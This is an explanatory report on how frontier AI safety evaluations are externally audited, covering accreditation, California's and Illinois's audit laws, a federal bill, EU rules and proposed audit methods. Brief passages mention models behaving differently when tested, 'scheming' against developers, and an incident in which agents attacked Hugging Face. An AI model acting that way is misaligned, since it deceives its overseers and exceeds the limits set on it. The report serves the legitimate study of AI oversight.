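# External auditing of frontier AI safety evaluations and the limits of its accuracy and capacity

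## What an external audit of an AI safety evaluation is

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish the results themselves. In an external audit, someone outside the company examines such a test, or the safety claim the company bases on it, judges it against a stated standard, and signs a conclusion. Accountants have long done the same for company finances. The practice is young in AI, and most outside scrutiny so far has come from research groups and government institutes that hold no official credential as auditors.

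A safety evaluation measures capabilities or tendencies of a model that bear on serious harm, or tests whether the safeguards around the model work. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous, and what it will do about them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes how this work usually proceeds. Company staff first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The public learns the outcome from a report or a "system card", a document about the model and its test results that the developer publishes alongside the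 model.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean letting a novice try, so the developer has to use indirect tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes the main ones. Software can ask the model a long set of questions and grade the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Specialists can probe the model by hand. In a "human uplift" study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

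Inferring the claim from those scores requires some assumptions. The questions must cover the steps that stop novices. The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a capable model can score low if they put in too little effort. The model must also not have behaved differently because it was being tested.

### Three kinds of outside check

An outsider can run new tests on the model. To check the bioweapon claim, they might ask virologists to write new questions, or try to get past the model's refusals with the tricks a malicious user would use. This way, the outsider doesn't repeat the developer's mistakes, but the new tests can have flaws of their own. When their results disagree with the developer's, somebody has to work out which to believe.

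Checking the developer's own tests and reasoning is a separate task, and much of it requires no access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes several approaches. The auditor can rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which tends to reveal coding errors or scores that shift with small changes of wording. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. The auditor can also review whether the tests measure the right thing, without rerunning them. A model might do well on questions about pathogens merely because it knows textbook microbiology, and questions about laboratory protocols reveal little unless those protocols are the real bottleneck for a weapon maker. This kind of review will not catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. Finally, the auditor can check for weak inferences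 and unstated assumptions in the developer's written argument from the scores to the conclusion that the model "cannot materially help a novice".

An auditor can also check whether the company followed its own safety framework. If the framework requires staff to run the biology tests on the final version of the model and a named executive to sign off before release, the auditor would check this more from records and interviews than from the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to judge companies against their stated policies as well as verify their claims. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" by how little the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Such checks barely existed at the end of 2025. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside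 assurance consisted largely of narrow technical evaluations and security certificates, with little evidence that it covered compliance with safety frameworks.

A company can follow its framework fully, and so pass a check of its conduct, while its claim about the model is false because its biology test was too hard to detect abilities that would already help a novice. A company can also skip a promised sign-off on a model that is in fact harmless. Someone who hears that a model "passed an external audit" therefore learns little without knowing whether the auditor checked the company's conduct, its claim, or both.

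Developers also hire outsiders simply as extra staff, to build a specialized test or help during a busy period. The Forum counts this as third-party assessment, though it is closer to contract work than to a check.

### Who vouches for the auditor

With an outside check, people have to decide whether to trust the auditor rather than the developer. Other industries deal with this through a chain of oversight. An auditor examines the developer's claim, an accreditation body examines the auditor, and a regulator (a government agency with legal powers) decides whether to require audits and what to do about a bad result. An association called Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the accreditation bodies, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) refers to it as the international authority on accreditation. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of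 auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

People often confuse certification with accreditation. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The developer receives it. Accreditation goes to the body that issues certificates or runs tests. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry that follows the international vocabulary, defines it as a demonstration of "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities. An accreditation to certify company procedures is therefore no evidence of skill in judging virology tests. Accreditation is generally optional, and ISO warns that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Companies use the terms loosely. OpenAI's *Security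 & privacy* page, for example, lists the company's certificates under the heading "Our accreditations".

Registration puts an auditor's name on an official list. A licence is legal permission to do the work, and working without one is unlawful. Registration can have some of the force of a licence, as it will in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, under one of two state laws of September 2026, nobody may sell certain AI audits from January 2029 without registering.

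Accreditation bodies apply a family of standards that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The numbering starts with ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the vocabulary, and each of the other standards applies to one type of organization. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* covers the standards for laboratories, inspectors and product certifiers. ISO recommends a separate standard for bodies that certify management systems, and the catalogue in iTeh's *ISO/CASCO* includes one for bodies that check claims. ISO wrote these standards for industry in general, so the matches in the last column below are loose.

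| Standard | Who has to meet it | Nearest job in the bioweapon example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Running a biology test on the model |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining the safeguards the developer has installed |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Judging whether the evidence supports the claim |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Checking that the company has a process for managing misuse risk |
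| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | Certifying the model itself |

The requirements are similar across the family. Competence means having people, equipment and methods suited to the particular job. Impartiality means having no stake in the result, and consistent operation means doing the same job the same way each time. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *Accreditation and certification* adds that an accreditor needs an expert for each sector it covers.

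An accreditor assessing a laboratory that runs bioweapon evaluations on frontier AI would need its own expert on such evaluations and an agreed account of what a good one looks like. The Frontier Model Forum reported in August 2025 that the field lacked technical standards for capability evaluations, and that few outside organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A laboratory can seek accreditation for its own method, but it then has to show that the method is valid, and disputes about bioweapon uplift evaluations are usually about whether the method is valid.

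### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Several frontier developers already hold an audited credential under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of procedures a company uses to run its AI work. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) named AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders in 2026.

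Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman Compliance, a private certification firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had issued its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to Microsoft, Mastermind, a firm accredited by the International Accreditation Service, certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant. Google's certification covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, described that certification as accredited too, but Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page does not name the certifier.

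OpenAI's certification status is less clear. The company displays a certification badge and describes a management system covering its consumer and business products and models, but doesn't name a certifier. The compliance table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps because the certificate is newer than the table.

These certificates don't establish whether a safety evaluation got the right answer. For the bioweapon claim, a certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 can confirm that the company has a procedure for assessing misuse, that someone is responsible for it and that staff recorded their decision. The company's management system could still conform to the standard if the biology questions were the wrong ones or the elicitation was weak. Google Cloud itself notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls",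 and CEPA notes that certification does not guarantee that Anthropic's model Claude "cannot be misused". AWS reported in November 2025 that it had completed its first follow-up audit "with no findings", but that result was about its management system, and the certificate covered four named AWS services.

Certifiers have become easier to hold to account, but this does not widen what they examine. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025 with requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. In January 2026, Britain's national accreditation body accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme. AWS and Google had obtained their certificates before the companion standard came out.

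As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to hold an official credential specifically for auditing frontier safety evaluations. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. The nearest official route is California's new scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", but no designations are publicly known.

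Private credentials have developed faster. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that act on their own, such as in customer service). To earn it, Sensiba audited a customer-service company while the accreditor watched. The accreditor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a private firm that also launched the standard and runs the technical tests itself, so these roles are much less separate than in Anthropic's case. A certificate for a customer-service agent also has little bearing on whether a frontier model can help with a pathogen.

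### Accuracy and capacity

The value of an official credential would depend on how often auditors were right and how much auditing they could do.

Accuracy is how well an auditor's conclusions match the truth, and an auditor can make two kinds of error. It can miss a problem and give false assurance, for example by endorsing the bioweapon claim when the model could take a novice through the hard steps. It can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a true claim, perhaps because the model scored well on textbook questions that have little to do with making a weapon. False alarms waste the developer's time and lead to needless safeguards, and enough of them would lead companies to ignore auditors. A single accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish between these errors. If twenty developers make the bioweapon claim and one of them is wrong, an auditor who approves all twenty is right 95% of the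 time but misses the only false claim.

Technical choices affect which way an audit errs. Weak elicitation leads to missed problems. The AI Security Institute warns of the opposite error when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, which inflates the result, so it keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Measuring how often an auditor errs requires known correct answers, and there are none for the bioweapon claim. A clean report followed by a year without incident is consistent with both a safe model and a dangerous one that nobody happened to misuse.

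Capacity is the staff, time, money and access that auditing takes. An auditor of the bioweapon claim needs people who understand both language models and pathogens, enough computing power to run the model many times, and the developer's consent to see the right version of the model and the test records. The AI Security Institute estimated one to two weeks for light, automated testing, including quality checks and a report. It estimated another week or two for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the deepest assessments, which involve full expert probing and sometimes an uplift study. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so a deep assessment would take up a fair part of the time between releases.

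Limited capacity makes an audit less accurate. The institute planned to start with quick automated tests, which it rated as low in accuracy, and to go deeper only if the results were worrying or surprising. If the quick test misses the biology problem, the expert session that might have found it never takes place. Limited access also reduces accuracy, because an auditor who has only the system card can follow the developer's argument but cannot tell whether the reported scores are real.

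## Laws and official rules on who may audit

In the United States, only Illinois has passed a law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and that requirement starts in January 2028. California has much more detailed rules for auditors but lets developers decide whether to hire one. Most other official texts are bills, recommendations or voluntary commitments. As of early December 2026, nobody had completed an audit under either state's law, so the texts are evidence of what auditors and developers will have to do, but not of how often the audits will be right.

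### What California already requires of developers

California regulated developers a year before it regulated their auditors. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

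To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's backers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea behind the version that passed, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the penalty for a materially false statement about compliance at up to $1 million per violation. To enforce that penalty, the state's Attorney General has to find out that a statement is false, which an auditor could help with.

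### Registration under AB 1405

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of auditors run by the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor who checks whether staff ran the promised biology tests and whether an executive gave the promised sign-off would probably be doing a covered audit. A laboratory that runs a new bioweapon test on the model probably would not, because it would be assessing the model rather than the company's controls. On this reading, the registry mainly governs checks of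 a company's conduct, and groups that only test models may not have to register.

Some of the early demand for registered auditors may have little to do with frontier safety. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists a California law, SB 1119, that requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits.

Registration mostly requires auditors to disclose information. An auditor must give its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and, if it makes claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, explains the basis for them.

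AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an entrance exam. Auditors must make sure that the team on each job has the necessary skills, although the Agency may add professional standards later. They must also follow widely recognized industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found few such standards for tests of dangerous capabilities. The registry will carry a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement.

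The conflict-of-interest rules are more demanding. An auditor must turn down a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's misuse controls could not later audit them. Individual auditors may not look for a job at a company while auditing it.

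An auditor also may not assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, that person worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Someone who left a developer's cybersecurity team last month could therefore audit its biology safeguards now, but would have to wait until a year after leaving to audit the cybersecurity work.

The rules are weaker for auditors who go to work for the developer they audited. Earlier drafts would have barred them from taking a job there within 12 months of finishing the audit. The enacted law only prohibits seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

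The law also lets developers keep paying their auditors, though it regulates the relationship. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assemblymember behind the bill, sees a possible conflict of interest in the contracts that evaluators sign with the companies they evaluate.

Every audit report must include the audit's scope and objectives, its results, and the documents needed to support them. It must suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the scope of the audit. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the work met the law's requirements. The report must also describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. These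 limitations may be the most useful part of the report for judging a clean result. If the auditor of the bioweapon claim never saw the original test records, for example, the auditor must disclose that in the report.

However, the report goes to the audited company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could in principle consult them after an accident.

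Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subject matter. If the Agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

For other auditors, enforcement starts with a complaint. Anyone can report misconduct through the Agency's website, and the Agency may then investigate. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who make a report. The Agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer it to the Attorney General, but must first give written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but removal would be a serious penalty for a specialist firm, which could no longer sell covered audits in California. An auditor who follows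 all the rules but misses a dangerous capability has not violated AB 1405.

### Designation under SB 813

The other law creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Auditors need not apply for it, and developers need not hire an IVO or have any covered audit to operate in California. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

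Under SB 813, the state examines prospective auditors. Applicants submit evidence of their competence, along with the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The Agency must consider at least their ability to assess an AI model's risks and identify suitable methods for doing so, their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest, and their independence from the companies they assess. The Agency decides how strict to be. For auditors of the bioweapon claim, it could require experience running uplift studies or accept a general background in AI testing.

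An IVO may take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but no part of the payment may depend on the result. This rule doesn't settle how to treat non-cash support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The Agency's criteria could specify whether to treat such credits as a normal cost of access or as a financial relationship that needs managing.

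It is also unclear whether a group that only tests models can become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a designated "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Mondaq interprets IVO status as a second tier on top of registration under AB 1405. But under another clause, the law doesn't require an IVO to audit compliance with state law in order to register. That clause seems meant to accommodate testing groups, and the Agency will have to decide to what extent it does.

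The suspension procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also cover conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. If the Agency learned that an IVO kept missing serious problems, it could suspend the IVO on that last ground.

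It may not learn about them from the IVO. Each IVO must send the Agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods, describes relevant changes in its governance and funding, and updates its application, but it doesn't have to include audit results. An earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safety measures were adequate. The enacted law dropped that requirement. It also lets IVOs redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

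The bill changed in more basic ways in the Legislature. In its original form, private bodies would have certified AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a legal presumption that it took reasonable care. The enacted law only makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. A later version of the bill gave the job to a new state commission, which would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such commission. It sets criteria for the auditor but no state standard for what counts as a safe model or an adequate biology test. Two well-qualified IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they chose different thresholds.

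AI companies will have some influence on the criteria, because the Agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also avoid duplicate work where practicable, by accepting audits that companies obtained to satisfy "substantially similar requirements" if those audits also meet the requirements here. Mondaq suggests that earlier work under ISO/IEC 42001 could count after an analysis of the gaps, though those gaps would be large for the bioweapon claim.

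### The deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought most of the work forward. His *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the Agency to publish the IVO criteria and procedures by 1 May 2027, instead of the January 2028 deadline in SB 813. The registry must open by 1 December 2027, about 13 months before the date in AB 1405. Mondaq's summary gives both May and December for the registry, but the Order sets only the December date.

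The Order leaves the start of the ban on unregistered auditing at 1 January 2029, so registration will be optional for about a year. The faster schedule has less legal force than the original one, because the Order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state. If the Agency misses the faster schedule, the dates in the two laws still apply. Even if it is on time, the first annual reports from IVOs are unlikely before mid-2028.

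### California's November 2026 recommendations

The same order called for advice on stronger rules, including whether to place IVOs on site at every large frontier developer. The Government Operations Agency responded on 18 November with a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

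The report's proposal would replace California's voluntary scheme with a mandatory one. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for developers, who would then undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. This would fill the gap left when SB 813 lost its audit standards. Auditors would need a state licence, and CalMatters reported that the state could revoke it if they lacked independence or technical expertise.

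The report is more tentative about who should choose the auditor. It recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing the month before that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. State assignment would remove some of that pressure, since an auditor who reported bad news could still get the next job. Developers would presumably still pay for the audits, because the report also proposes a surcharge on their audit fees, with the money going to a public computing programme.

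Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says it would also give auditors full access to the people and information they need and let the state see their findings unredacted. Under AB 1405, the state may see none of the findings.

Developers would bear the burden of proving that they comply with the standards. If one could not, a court could forbid it to develop the model any further until it did. Evidence about dangerous capabilities is often inconclusive. For example, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a developer's biology test was hard enough. The developer would probably go ahead if the state had to prove a violation, but when the developer has to prove compliance, the doubt counts against it. That should reduce the number of dangerous models that get through, but also hold up more safe ones.

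These recommendations are not law. Legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before returning to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom supports the plan, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor in January, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra also endorsed standards and independent verification when he welcomed the report. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but it could take effect sooner if legislators passed it in a special session or, by a two-thirds vote, as an urgency measure. Wiblin expects companies that sue to argue that the law violates free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or, in the case of shutdown orders, denies due process.

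### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026, despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws of this kind. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later. It applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, who will have to hire an independent third party for an annual audit.

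The statute, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. Clark Hill and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* both describe a broader audit of compliance with the whole law, which would include duties such as publishing transparency reports. The quoted wording supports the narrower reading.

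In either case the auditor checks the developer's conduct. Wilson Sonsini explains that the report must address whether the developer "substantially" complied, which allows for minor lapses. A developer could pass with a biology test that is too easy, as long as it ran the test it had promised. The auditor may recommend a better test, but the law doesn't clearly make the test's quality part of the verdict.

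Illinois sets loose qualifications for auditors. According to Clark Hill, they need demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety, and must be independent and free of financial conflicts. Illinois has no counterpart to California's registry or its IVO designation, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is expert enough. It can choose a demanding auditor or one who barely meets the standard.

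Illinois gives auditors better access. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may impose security and confidentiality rules. An auditor could therefore compare the company's public account of a biology test with the full version.

The public also gets more information than it would under AB 1405. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the Attorney General and the responsible state agency. Redactions could still remove details that an outside expert would need to judge the auditor's reasoning.

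Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that the Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the Attorney General can enforce it. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, and bad publicity from a failed audit might cost it more. The fines also target developers, and Illinois has no registry from which to remove a careless auditor.

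### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create two kinds of outside check at the national level. One is an annual audit of whether a developer followed its own framework, required for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, much as in Illinois.

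Federally licensed IVOs would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Beyond compliance, the IVO would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test measures that balance directly. For the bioweapon claim, the IVO would have to weigh a small and uncertain chance of a disaster against benefits such as faster medical research.

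The Commerce Department would license the IVOs after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. It would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, if technical change made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified failed to mitigate catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In that last case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate remedies, and that the failure occurred because the developer refused to carry them out.

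This rule ties an auditor's licence to whether its conclusion was right, which neither California's nor Illinois's enacted law does explicitly. It gives auditors a strong reason to investigate thoroughly. It also encourages them to report every conceivable weakness and recommend a remedy for each, since a missed problem could end their business and a false alarm would harm them much less. The rule only works if someone finds out that the IVO was wrong, which could take an accident or a later investigation.

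If Congress passed the bill, Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. IVOs would submit their assessment reports to the department through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

### The White House Accord, New York and the European Union

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement. It came as leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach that Mondaq describes as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the heads of leading companies had also committed, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, to having independent third-party auditors evaluate their models. Such commitments could produce audits sooner than Illinois will. But a company that abandons a voluntary commitment breaks no audit law, and no regulator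 decides whether the auditor it chooses is qualified.

New York has its own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025. Like SB 53, it deals mainly with safety frameworks and reporting. Latham & Watkins found nothing in it comparable to the Illinois audit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, but lets developers do this work themselves. Developers can sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice to help show compliance. Those who sign agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, alongside the internal tests. The EU regulator can also conduct its own investigations.

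A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the commitment just when more models need testing. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. The developer decides who meets these criteria, but has to justify the choice to the European Commission's AI Office. It also has to give the Office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

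The AI Office's enforcement powers came into force in August 2026. It can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Developers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access. The Next Web reported that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. When the Commission appoints the evaluator, the developer has no say in the choice, and the findings go directly to the body that can impose the fine. But these evaluations are optional for the AI Office, and no model has to pass one before release.

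### The rules compared

| Regime | Is an outside audit mandatory? | Who qualifies? | Who picks and pays? | Who sees the findings? | What sanction exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors who meet the conflict rules | Developer | Developer | Auditor: removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 | No | Auditors designated by the state | Developer | No duty to disclose audit results | IVO: suspension or loss of designation |
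| California, November 2026 recommendations | Would be | State-licensed auditors | Developer pays; the state might pick | The state, unredacted | Auditor: loss of licence. Developer: court limits on development |
| Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Independent experts in frontier-model safety; no licence | Developer | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Developer: fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
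| FRONTIER Act bill | Would be | Competent third parties for compliance audits; licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Developer, for compliance audits | Commerce Department and participating states, for IVO assessments | IVO: loss of licence |
| White House Accord | No, voluntary | No legal test | No legal rule | No legal rule | None in audit law |
| New York | No | No audit rule | No audit rule | No audit rule | None for lacking an audit |
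| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Evaluators with relevant expertise and security | Developer | AI Office receives available reports | None specific to the Code; the AI Act's fines still apply |
| EU AI Act | Only if the AI Office decides to evaluate | AI Office staff or appointed experts | The Commission picks | AI Office | Developer: fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

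## Proposed methods for carrying out an audit

California's and Illinois's laws leave auditors to choose most of their own methods. Researchers, evaluators and developers have published audit designs that partly fill this gap, the most complete being from Brundage and colleagues. These designs explain what would make an auditor's conclusion trustworthy, but nobody has measured how often audits that follow them reach the right answer, and the most demanding versions have not been tried. No single design covers every step, but together they give roughly the following sequence.

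### Fixing the claim and the standard

An auditor needs a claim that evidence could contradict. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined a safety claim in September as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety. Under this definition, the claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into one structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity.

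By that definition, the claim "the model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon" is still too vague to audit. The auditor and the developer would have to agree on who counts as a novice, how much help is material compared with an internet search, and whether the claim covers the model with its safeguards switched off. They would also have to agree on the standard, for instance a test score above which the developer must add safeguards. If they leave this until the results are in, either side can adjust the definitions or the standard to fit the results.

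A developer that writes both its safety claims and the standard for judging them can set itself an easy test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves. They also want audits to cover the whole company, including its information security and internal use of unreleased models, because a model can do harm before customers have access to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote it to address the risk of "scheming", where a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals.

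Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for such audits. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about losing control of their models, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of the model's intentions may only show that training taught it to do well on such tests. Her objection has less force against the bioweapon claim, because experts can at least list the steps where novices get stuck and write questions about them. For scheming, an auditor might have to report the evidence without giving a pass or a fail.

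### Checking independence

Next, the auditor looks for ties that could bias its judgment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organizations that evaluate AI, has written a standard for evaluators, AEF-1, with a checklist to fill in. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out several gaps in it. One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, which doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company,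 published in November 2026, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". Other rules are stricter. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to look for a job at a company while auditing it.

AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that audits it, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose a competitor's equity stake. This could matter for Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, although Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls it.

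Better forms would close most of these gaps. They would do less to reduce the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with developers. Having the state assign auditors, as California has suggested, would address that pressure more directly.

### Agreeing access and collecting records

Auditors then negotiate what they may see. In Brundage and colleagues' design, this includes the model's internal workings, training process, allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. For the most sensitive material, the developer could let a few members of the audit team read documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarize material that no outsider may read, though the auditor would have to trust the summary.

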